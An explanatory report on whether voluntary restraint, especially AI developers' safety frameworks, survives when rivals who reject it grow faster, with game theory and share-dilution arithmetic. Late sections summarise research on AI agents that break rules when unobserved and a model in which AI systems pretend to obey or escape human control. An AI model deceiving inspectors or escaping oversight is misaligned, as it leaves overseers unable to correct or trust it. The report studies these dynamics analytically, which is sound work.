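# Does voluntary restraint survive when those who reject it grow faster?

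## What voluntary restraint is and how it can fail

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

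Voluntary restraint means accepting a limit that nobody could force on you, as when a government caps its carbon emissions or gives up a class of weapon. Others may refuse the same limit and grow faster as a result. The question is whether the restraint then lasts.

### What counts as voluntary restraint

Voluntary restraint here means a limit that an actor accepts although no higher authority could impose it, and that the actor can later drop. Actors that have accepted the limit are adopters, and all others are non-adopters. Treaties count as voluntary restraint because, although they bind in law, no world government can make a state sign one, and a state that has signed can usually leave. A company is subject to a government that could impose a limit, so its pledge counts as voluntary as long as no government rule in force requires the same thing.

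Once such a rule exists, the limit is regulation, though the border between regulation and voluntary restraint is not always clear. By late 2025, twelve developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models had published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The company still writes the limits and can change them, so their content remains largely voluntary even where the law requires the company to keep to them.

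An actor restrains itself only when it gives up something it wanted. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but left it alone because it would harm others. For geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, though that figure is open to dispute. Unlike the project, this report also counts restraint with a selfish motive, as when a state gives up a weapon partly because it fears its neighbour's.

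The last thing that can be mistaken for voluntary restraint is a limit that requires no sacrifice. States are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, and *Information and International Agreements* (2010) describes how they respond by negotiating "shallow" treaties that mostly write down the status quo. Violations are then rare because the states have promised to do what they would have done anyway. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) concludes that a high rate of compliance may reflect undemanding treaties more than real cooperation. Anthropic had a similar option in 2026. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for its most capable future models in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A limit of that kind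 would survive any amount of competition, so its survival would not show that real restraint can survive.

### The collective action problem

A limit that requires giving something up is hard to keep alone. The usual explanation is the collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI companies that can either maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety or cut it to move faster. The paper uses letters for the payoffs, but the table below uses invented numbers to make the structure easier to see. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

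| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

A does better by racing even if it fully trusts B to hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is larger for every *p* from 0 to 1.

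Suppose instead that customers leave a developer that cuts safety when a careful rival is available, so that racing against a restrained opponent earns 2 instead of 5. If both race, customers have no careful rival to switch to, and the payoff stays at 1. The expected payoff from racing is now 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p*, the probability that the opponent holds back, exceeds one half. Trust, which made no difference before, now determines which choice is better. Both players holding back has become a stable outcome, but both racing is still stable too, so the change makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

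Askell and colleagues identify five things that make restraint more attractive, and four of them are changes to the payoffs in the table. Restraint is easier to choose when mutual restraint is worth more (the 3), when a party that holds back alone loses less (the 0), when the party that exploits it gains less (the 5), and when a race between everybody turns out worse (the 1). The fifth is more trust (*p*). Anthropic's case against pausing alone is mainly about what the lone restrained party loses (the 0). In its view, a developer that stopped while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the world less safe.

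The table is also too pessimistic, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Rivals usually meet more than once, so they can build trust and punish betrayal. Companies can also choose how much to invest in safety, while the table gives them only two options. But they often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

The table's bigger omission, for this report, is growth. A and B stay the same size from round to round. In a real contest, the winnings from one round help fund the next, so a developer that races while its rival holds back may later have more money, computing power and customers. The growth gap is the non-adopters' growth rate minus the adopters' growth rate. If it stays positive for long enough, the restrained developer can keep its promise fully and still lose influence every year.

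### Dilution, weakening and exit

That last outcome is dilution, one of three ways restraint can fail, along with weakening and exit. Leakage and secret cheating often accompany these failures and are easy to confuse with them.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Adopters' share of the total falls because non-adopters grow faster | Countries with emissions caps under the Kyoto Protocol came to produce a smaller part of world emissions as China's and India's grew |
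| Weakening | Adopters stay inside the commitment but rewrite it to demand less | Anthropic kept its safety policy in 2026 and took the pause pledge out |
| Exit | An adopter openly leaves the commitment | North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 |
| Leakage | Restrained activity moves to non-adopters, which cancels part of what the restraint achieved | A steelmaker closes a plant in a country that taxes carbon and opens one in a country that does not |
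| Secret cheating | An actor professes the limit and breaks it | The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after joining the convention that bans such weapons |

Dilution can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. Every adopter may honour the limit fully, and the limit may prevent just as much harm among adopters as before, but it covers a smaller share of the world. Weakening and exit, by contrast, are decisions that change what adopters do or have promised to do.

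Whether a change counts as weakening or exit depends on what one takes the commitment to be. Williams and Freund record in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped the pause pledge and moved its more demanding future security standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, but lowered none of its existing protections. This is exit if the commitment was only the pause pledge, and weakening if it was the whole policy. Weakening seems the better description, because Anthropic kept publishing and revising the policy and added new reporting duties to it.

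A company may drop a requirement because it has learned that the requirement was pointless, so not every revision is a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that appeared to have weakened over time, and complained that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The developers' control over the whole process makes this worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that they design the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and make revisions unilaterally.

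Leakage and dilution both show up as growth among non-adopters, but the restraint causes only the leakage. Suppose adopters cut some harmful activity from 100 units to 90 while non-adopters go from 100 to 130. The adopters' share falls from 50% to about 41%. If the non-adopters would have reached 126 without the restraint, then only 4 of their 30 units of growth are leakage, which cancels 40% of the adopters' cut. The restraint still leaves the total 6 units lower than it would have been, but someone who attributed all 30 units to it would conclude that it had increased the total.

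Those who cheat secretly are still counted as adopters, so the count is too high. The remedy is inspection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats this access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and commits Anthropic to it whether or not others follow.

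The three failures do not have a fixed order. Adopters may lose share, be hurt by the loss, and then rewrite the limit or abandon it. But Anthropic weakened its policy because of dilution it expected. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Non-adopters can also become adopters, whether by persuasion, imitation, pressure or law, which is called conversion. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed. With enough conversion, a restrained group can gain share even while each of its members grows slowly.

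### Faster by what measure?

The claim that non-adopters grow faster is meaningless unless it specifies what is growing, which might be market share, compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), downloads, tonnes of carbon dioxide or warheads. These quantities can grow at different rates. For example, an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can spread widely while earning its developer almost nothing.

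A company that adopts voluntary restraint can outsell its rivals while a foreign competitor closes in on its technology. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Amodei called for slower AI development in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was winning the commercial race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock-market listing in preparation. Amodei, however, was worried about American companies' technical lead over Chinese ones. He warned that if American companies slowed by more than that lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", referring to the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz, 2026).

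The number of adopters is another possible measure of restraint, but it can mislead because it can rise while the limit each adopter accepts stays slight. Published frameworks increased from one in 2023 to twelve. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the best reached 34%, the worst 8% and the median 18%.

The right measure depends on how the harm comes about. The climate responds to total emissions, so the adopters' share matters mainly as a guide to how much their cuts can still achieve. If the danger is one reckless developer with a very capable model, the relevant measure is how close that developer is to the frontier, and its market share hardly matters.

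Market share alone can also mislead. If adopters' annual revenue grows from $60 billion to $90 billion while non-adopters' grows from $40 billion to $110 billion, the adopters' share falls from 60% to 45% even though their revenue has risen by half. The limit is failing if its purpose was to govern most of the market, but if careful developers only needed enough money to keep doing safety research, they now have more than before.

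The dates a study covers matter nearly as much. A study of Anthropic that ended in March 2026 would have recorded that the company abandoned its pledge to pause. Yet in November the company put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, citing safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A study that tracks pledges would therefore reach a different conclusion about 2026 than one that tracks conduct.

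The hardest comparison to make is with what would have happened without the restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says the company's strategy could make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist. Both claims make this comparison, but they come from an interested party, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check them. An outsider can compare adopters with their own earlier trend, or with similar actors that refused the limit, but neither comparison isolates the effect of restraint. Downs and colleagues warned that selection biases the lessons people draw from compliance with treaties. The same problem arises here because actors that expect a limit to do them little harm are the most likely to accept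 it, so adopters will tend to look as if restraint had done them no harm.

The question can therefore be tested in two parts, given a specific limit, a specific measure and two dates. The first is whether the adopters' share of that measure fell further than it would have if they had never accepted the limit. The second is whether adopters that lost share were more likely than the others to weaken the limit or leave it. The answers can differ, since adopters may lose a lot of share because of a limit and still keep it, or weaken it while gaining share.

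## The argument that restraint eliminates itself

The best-known argument that restraint cannot survive when those who reject it grow faster comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), an essay about overpopulation. The essay illustrates the collective action problem with a shared pasture. Each herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so the herds grow until the pasture is bare.

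Hardin, an American ecologist, then considered the remedy of asking people to hold back for the common good. He thought it would fail because people who listened would leave fewer descendants than people who did not. He called this part of the essay "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating".

### Darwin on birth control

Hardin took the argument from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, who had presented it at the centenary of his grandfather's *On the Origin of Species*. Suppose a government asks couples to have small families. Half of them agree and have two children each, while the other half ignore the request and have three. If children make the same choice as their parents, the couples who limit their families will make up 40% of the next generation and 31% of the one after, even though no one has changed their mind.

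Darwin expected *Homo contracipiens*, the variety of human that uses contraception, to die out in this way and *Homo progenitivus* to replace it. He allowed that this might take hundreds of generations. At 25 years each, 200 generations is 5,000 years, so he was not forecasting the next century.

Hardin held that the result is the same whether parents pass on the attitude through their genes or by teaching, and he applied the argument to every case in which society asks someone exploiting a commons to stop for reasons of conscience. He also thought such appeals put people in a painful position, because they expect open blame if they refuse and secret contempt if they agree while others carry on as before. That gives people who restrain themselves a reason to quit, which is a different problem from their having fewer descendants.

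His own solution was for society to take away the freedom to breed. One can reject that policy and still think he was right about conscience.

### The five premises

Companies and states do not have children, but they do grow. A company that turns down profitable business has less money to invest next year, and a state that limits its industry may have a smaller economy to tax. Restated for them, the argument has five premises:

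1. **Variation:** some actors accept the limit and others do not.
2. **Cost:** the limit slows the growth of those who accept it.
3. **Persistence:** adopters go on being adopters as they grow.
4. **Little conversion:** few non-adopters take up the limit.
5. **Influence follows size:** an actor with a smaller share has less say over what happens.

If all five conditions hold for long enough, adopters become a negligible part of the total and restraint stops mattering. The first three are close to the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. Darwin took the fourth for granted. The fifth is needed because dilution does not harm an adopter that can get what it wants with a small share.

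### Three versions set in the future

Even a tiny difference in growth rates matters if it compounds for long enough, and the argument has attracted people who think about the very distant future. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies it to civilisations spreading between the stars. In the paper, settlers reach a star, build up resources and send ships to settle other stars, each of which belongs to whoever arrives first.

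Suppose a colony at the frontier waits until it has 1,000 ships. If one ship in 500 survives the journey, the colony founds two others. A rival could leave earlier with 500 ships, found one colony and get ahead. As long as the number of colonies at the frontier is growing, some settlers can give up that growth to move faster. The frontier therefore ends up with the behaviour that covers the most distance per unit of time while each colony founds, on average, just one other. Hanson expresses this as maximising *x*/*T*, distance over time, subject to *G* ≥ 1, where *G* is the number of new colonies per colony.

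A colony that stops to build a lasting civilisation falls behind, so faster colonies determine how the frontier behaves. Hanson, an economist, compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. This is a more limited defeat for restraint than his title suggests. The fastest settlers take the new territory but ignore whatever is not worth exploiting quickly. Hanson leaves open whether slower settlers with other preferences would later use what is left.

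His result also requires many generations of colonies. *Space races*, a later study of rapid settlement, considers ships that make very long journeys, so there are few generations and competition might lead to different strategies.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines people who have copied their minds into computers. Some of them hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it is more efficient. Others prefer to do things for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, and are outcompeted. Bostrom worries that this kind of competition could eliminate everyone who still makes time for love, art or play, but says there is no strong reason to think it will or won't.

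The version of the argument closest to the present is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to do better. Companies then copy the agents that do best. A developer that builds altruistic agents loses to developers that build less altruistic ones, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

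None of the three shows that restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage. Hanson and Bostrom assume it, and Hendrycks infers it from the fact that an unrestrained agent has more options. But extra options can hurt an agent if other people know about them. For example, a client who knows that one bookkeeper would never steal and another would steal whenever it was safe will hire the first. Hendrycks's inference works best where nobody can tell restrained agents from unrestrained ones.

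### Variation

Somebody almost always refuses a limit, and one holdout is enough to start the process. Bostrom considered preventing unrestrained types from arising at all but dismissed the idea, because some people already have such preferences and stopping new ones from appearing might require a society that banned all experiment.

A better objection is that natural selection is dependable in large populations over many generations, and some of the groups in question are very small. Among twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks, or the handful of states with nuclear weapons, one discovery, lawsuit or change of leader can outweigh years of slightly faster growth. For such groups, the argument describes a tendency that luck may easily overwhelm.

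### Does restraint slow growth?

Hardin himself mentioned a case in which restraint does not eliminate itself. Birds that try to raise too many chicks cannot feed them all, so they leave fewer descendants than birds that raise a moderate number. He thought humans had escaped this check because welfare states support children whose parents fail to provide for them. If he was right, whether restraint leaves people with fewer descendants depends on conditions that people can change.

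Boudry and Friederich make this point against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce and often want those traits. Customers and regulators could do the same for AI. Boudry argues again in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts that AI systems will become flatterers instead of conquerors, because developers select them for pleasing their users.

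Boudry and Friederich also point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. These are good counterexamples to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but they are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint survives, because regulation and liability law were partly responsible for the improvement. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI can fail in more ways than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well.

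*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment with populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, so the market paid nothing extra for care. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, which received an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

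In a market that fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. A second market did not penalise mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. Agents there initially spent 309 units on an answer that earned them 100, which would bankrupt an average agent in its fifth round. The survivors wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have decided to sacrifice accuracy for shorter answers.

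In eight of the ten runs of this second market, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, so Darwin's process had run to completion. But the researchers had built in the cost by charging agents for working and paying nothing for accuracy. The experiment shows that selection can remove a good trait that nobody is trying to remove, if the trait happens to go along with something expensive. It doesn't show how often real markets are like that. The first market made the same agents more careful.

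Customers and regulators may still be unable to recognise the trait they want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. A buyer who cannot tell a careful developer from one that merely looks careful will not pay extra for the careful one, so the second premise holds after all.

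### Competing now and holding back later

Another way to avoid falling behind is to postpone the restraint. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group of humans could use an equivalent of any strategy that an AI with bad aims and similar resources might use to gain influence. Suppose that humans control 99% of all resources and the AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could copy what the AI does. Each group should then do as well as the AI on average, so the humans would expect to keep their 99%. The influence they gained would be useful for almost any purpose, so they could decide later what to do with it.

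Carl Shulman has applied similar reasoning to space settlement. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another, the Locusts, that only wants to expand. The first civilisation can settle a star before creating happy lives there, so its good intentions need not slow its expansion much.

This answers Darwin's argument only where the restraint is about how to use the gains from competing, rather than how to compete. A company that promises to give away most of its profits in twenty years can compete as hard as anyone until then. But a developer that has promised to stop training when its safeguards fall behind cannot copy a rival that carries on and honour the promise later, because copying the rival already breaks it. A state also cannot copy its neighbour's nuclear tests and still refrain from testing. Most of the limits in this report are limits on how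 to compete.

Even an actor that only postpones restraint may never exercise it, because if the competition does not end, holding back never becomes safe. Bostrom notes that some of his art-loving agents might survive only by permanently suppressing their love of art. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that good values may be unable to compete in the long run with "locust-like" values, meaning the pursuit of growth and power for their own sake, even if people have learned to make AI systems that do what their makers want.

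### Teaching, imitation and large families

Darwin assumes that couples never change their minds, but companies and governments do. If adopters abandon or weaken the limit, restraint disappears sooner than it would through the dilution he predicted. So a failure of the third premise does not help restraint. Restraint needs non-adopters to change their minds, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

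Hardin was wrong to say that it makes no difference whether parents pass on their attitudes by genes or by teaching. He asked what the point of education would be if teaching did not work, but teachers mostly teach other people's children, so a belief can gain followers even if those who hold it have few children of their own. Boudry and Friederich observe something similar in business, where companies constantly borrow practices from competitors. The more they do so, the less a company's conduct depends on its own past, and the weaker natural selection becomes.

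Family size is the natural test, since it was Darwin's example. World population was growing by about 2% a year in the 1960s, according to Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024), a history of Hardin's essay and its influence. Growth had slowed to just over 1% by the time of Bostrom (2009), which also noted that fertility had fallen dramatically in rich countries. Small families had spread where, on Darwin's reasoning, people who wanted them should have been a shrinking share of the population. But conscience probably had little to do with it, since many parents preferred a small family once they could have one. The case therefore shows that a habit can spread despite a reproductive disadvantage, but it is only weak evidence that a sacrifice can.

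Religious groups with very large families are a harder test. Here the members are the non-adopters, and a child who leaves and has a small family is a convert to restraint. Bostrom's 2004 paper cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a Christian sect in which the average woman had nine children. If women elsewhere have two, the sect's share of the population grows as long as it keeps more than two children in nine, or 22%, assuming that nobody joins from outside and the sect is still small. The Hutterites did expand, so evidently too few left to prevent it.

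The same paper cites a finding that Roman Catholic women had about 20% more children than women of other religions. A group with that advantage still loses population share if more than one in six of its children leave and adopt the smaller family size. Conversion can therefore cancel a modest growth gap, but a gap as large as the Hutterites' would require a much larger share of children to leave.

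Imitation can also work against restraint. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable AI designs to copy more capable designs, whatever made those designs succeed. If a company that drops its safety limits pulls ahead, its rivals may conclude that they should drop theirs. A practice is likely to spread when its adopters look successful, or when others have some separate reason to join them. Knowing that companies imitate each other is not enough to predict whether they will copy restraint or the rejection of it.

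### Does influence follow size?

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, but hold a steadily smaller share of the world's wealth. The second is dilution, and whether it matters depends on what the restrained actor wants. A community that wants only to live by its own rules could do so indefinitely with 1% of the world's wealth, provided that the owners of the other 99% left it alone.

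Bostrom doubts that richer neighbours would leave a restrained minority alone. They might seize its property or get governments to pass laws in their favour. And if the aim was to protect the whole world from some danger, a restrained 1% achieves little. He does allow that small parties can make alliances, so some restrained agents might end up on the winning side with a guarantee of safety.

Small actors can also lead by example. Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's safety framework with a similar one, although Anthropic was much smaller than Google. But this kind of influence depends on the larger party's willingness to follow, so it is likely to fail when following requires a large sacrifice, which is also when it would be most valuable. The fifth premise therefore seems roughly right for limits that require large sacrifices and often wrong for limits that require small ones.

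### Commons that their users govern

Hardin's alternative to conscience was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant taxes, fines and property rights. Voluntary taxes, he wrote, would favour people without a conscience. Coercion targets the second premise. If refusing the limit sets people back as much as accepting it does, those who refuse no longer grow faster.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that the coercion need not come from a government or a private owner. She and her colleagues drew on more than 500 case studies of shared fisheries, forests, pastures and water supplies, some of which their users had kept in good condition for centuries. Distillations lists four features that the successful ones had in common:

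- clear boundaries around the commons
- monitoring of the resource and the people who use it
- penalties that start small and increase
- a way of settling disputes

Ostrom's first case was the West Basin, a groundwater reserve under Los Angeles. Users were pumping out three times the sustainable amount, and seawater was seeping in. In the 1940s they formed an association to share information and build trust. They cut back their pumping and injected fresh water to keep the sea out. By the 1980s the basin was no longer critically overdrawn. In Maine, lobster fishers divided the coast into territories and punished people who broke the rules, though state laws from the 1870s protecting small and egg-bearing lobsters had already steadied the catch.

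This evidence refutes Hardin's claim that a commons must end in ruin unless the state or an owner takes it over. It is weaker evidence against his argument about conscience, because Ostrom's communities watched each other and punished cheats rather than relying on goodwill alone. The West Basin's users also took decades to fix their problem, and they had the advantage of knowing who the other users were.

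Boundaries are the hardest condition to meet in the cases this report covers. Fishing communities in Newfoundland had depended on cod for centuries. Between 1959 and 1968 the yearly catch rose from 360,000 tons to 810,000, and ships working far offshore took about 80% of it. Restraint by the small boats near the coast could not have saved the fish. In 1977 Canada claimed the waters within 200 miles of its shores, and later closed its ports to foreign vessels. Canadian companies then expanded, the cod continued to decline, and in 1992 the government stopped the fishing, which put 30,000 people out of work. Keeping out non-adopters therefore helps only if those inside the boundary accept a limit.

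No such boundary surrounds the development of AI or weapons, which a newcomer can begin without asking the existing users. Enforcement also gets harder with delay. When Wei Dai suggested that space colonists could police each other, Hanson replied in a March 1998 email that the resources needed to catch a ship that has slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with its lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson concludes that the character of our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during one crucial era. The equivalent for a technology race would be to agree on enforcement before anyone has a long lead.

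### A single decision-maker

Bostrom concludes that groups like those Ostrom studied could not solve the problem in the long run. A state could favour restrained people within its borders, but that would make it less productive than states that did not, and selection would then act between states. He adds that a state that foresaw this might abandon its policy before losing anything. Anthropic's reasoning when it dropped its pause pledge fits that description well.

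Bostrom's answer is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax fast-growing activities and subsidise restrained ones without falling behind, because it would have no outside competitors. Some versions would hardly disturb ordinary life. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom also includes a widely shared moral code, if it provides for its own enforcement.

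In 2026, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research made a narrower proposal along these lines when announcing work by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on AI systems that can evolve. It recommended that humans keep complete, centralised control over how such systems reproduce.

The main danger of a singleton is oppression, which Bostrom acknowledges it could make global and permanent. Competition between states discourages some bad policies as well as some good ones, and a singleton would remove both effects. It would also have to stay honest for as long as it lasted. In a reply to Hardin, Crowe (1969) wrote that a regulatory agency is usually created in response to public anger, then gradually won over by the industry once the public loses interest, until it recruits its staff from the companies it oversees. Central control can also fail in simpler ways. Distillations cites a 1988 report that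 found Ghana's forests more vulnerable under the state than under the tribal groups that had owned them before.

An enforcer also cannot make up for poor inspection with harsher penalties. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that can obey, disobey openly, pretend to obey or escape human control. In one example, obeying reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, and inspectors make the wrong judgement one time in ten. If a penalty takes away a fraction *f* of growth, an obedient system keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.1*f*) of its growth, because inspectors sometimes punish it by mistake. A disobedient system keeps 1 − 0.9*f*, and a pretender keeps 0.85 whatever the penalty. Obeying is the best choice only if *f* is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range disobeying is better, and above it obedient systems lose so much growth to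 mistaken punishment that pretending is better.

A singleton might be less necessary if agreements were easier to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that new competitive pressures could favour "the least morally conscientious actors", but also suggests that AI could make new kinds of cooperation possible. AI delegates might negotiate with each other, report only the deal they reached and forget everything else. Rivals could then discuss things they now keep secret, which would help them reach an agreement, though someone would still have to enforce it.

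### What would test the premises

The conclusion follows arithmetically from the five premises, as long as the growth gap does not shrink to nothing. Whether the premises hold and the gap lasts are questions of fact, and the answers may differ from one limit to another.

| Premise | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Which actors able to cause the harm have accepted the limit | All of them have, and newcomers do so too |
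| Cost | Adopters' growth compared with that of similar non-adopters | Adopters grow as fast or faster |
| Persistence | How often adopters weaken the limit or leave | Most give it up before the growth gap has had time to matter |
| Little conversion | The combined size of actors that join, minus those that leave | Adopters gain more from joiners than they lose to the growth gap |
| Influence follows size | Whether others still copy or obey adopters whose share has fallen | Adopters' rules go on shaping what non-adopters do |

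Variation in restraint is easy to observe, and anyone who keeps a membership list can count who joins and leaves. It is much harder to measure how much restraint slows growth, because those who accept a limit differ in other ways from those who reject it. The best evidence would come from cases in which something unrelated to growth decided who adopted the limit, such as a narrowly won election.

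How best to preserve a limit also depends on whether adopters usually lose share before they give it up. If they do, closing the growth gap should help. If they usually give it up while their share is still steady or rising, they are reacting to what they expect rivals to do, and credible information about those rivals may do more good than help with growth.

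## How fast a restrained group loses its share

If the growth gap never closes, adopters' share will eventually become negligible, but this may take ten years or several hundred. The time depends on the size of the gap and how many actors switch groups, and school algebra is enough to calculate it. The growth rates in the examples are illustrative.

### The basic formula

If adopters have a share *s*, non-adopters have 1 − *s*. The arithmetic is simpler with odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), which is the adopters' size divided by the non-adopters' size. A 60% share gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

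If adopters grow continuously at rate *a*, their size after *t* years is their starting size times e^(*at*), where e is about 2.718. Non-adopters growing at rate *n* reach their starting size times e^(*nt*). Dividing the first by the second gives

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(−*dt*)

where *d* is the growth gap, *n* − *a*.

If adopters start with a 60% share and the gap is 15 percentage points a year (*d* = 0.15), their odds after ten years are 1.5 × e^(−1.5), or about 0.33. A share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so their share is then 0.33/1.33, or 25%. Their odds halve every 4.6 years. Darwin's two kinds of family follow the same rule in steps, with the odds falling by a third each generation.

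The result is sensitive to the gap, as these figures for a group that starts with 60% show:

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years for the odds to halve | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 14 | 48% | 36% |
| 15 | 4.6 | 25% | 7% |
| 30 | 2.3 | 7% | 0.4% |

The adopters' growth rate affects their share only through the gap between it and their rivals' growth rate. Adopters growing at 40% a year against rivals growing at 55% lose share as fast as adopters growing at 5% against rivals growing at 20%.

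At any moment, the share is falling at a yearly rate of *d* × *s*(1 − *s*). With a 15-point gap, that is 3.75 points a year when adopters hold half of the total, but only 0.7 points when they hold 95%. So a dominant group gets little warning. Its share would fall from 95% to 81% in the first ten years and to 49% in the next ten.

This curve has a good record in other fields. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that it fitted a wide variety of cases of a new technology replacing an old one. Epidemiologists also use it. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* includes a model that gives each variant of the virus a fixed growth rate and projects its share of infections. These successes support the arithmetic, but they don't show that restraint creates a growth gap.

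A positive gap is at least plausible for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safety measures could slow a country's AI development, which makes them harder to adopt when other countries seem unlikely to do the same. But restraint may not cause all of an observed gap, because small newcomers often grow quickly whatever their principles. If 10 of the gap's 15 points would exist without the limit, adopters would still have fallen from 60% to 36%, so the limit accounts for less than a third of the share they lost.

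### A steady flow of converts

So far nobody has changed sides. Now let a fraction *c* of the non-adopters, measured by size, accept the limit each year, while a fraction *r* of the adopters leave. The share then changes at a yearly rate of

−*d* × *s*(1 − *s*) + *c*(1 − *s*) − *r* × *s*

The first term is dilution, the second is conversion and the third is exit.

If nobody leaves, *r* is zero and the expression factorises into (1 − *s*)(*c* − *ds*). If *c* is smaller than *d*, the adopters' share settles at *c*/*d*. If *c* is larger, their share rises to 100%. With a 15-point gap and 6% of non-adopters converting each year, the share settles at 0.06/0.15, or 40%, where adopters lose 3.6 points a year to dilution and gain 3.6 from converts.

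The group's share approaches 40% wherever it starts. Adopters who begin with 60% decline to about 50% after ten years and then approach 40% slowly. Adopters who begin with 10% rise to 31% over the same period, even though each of them is growing more slowly than its rivals. Darwin's conclusion therefore fails with a fairly modest flow of converts, because as adopters become scarce, they lose less share to dilution and have more non-adopters to recruit.

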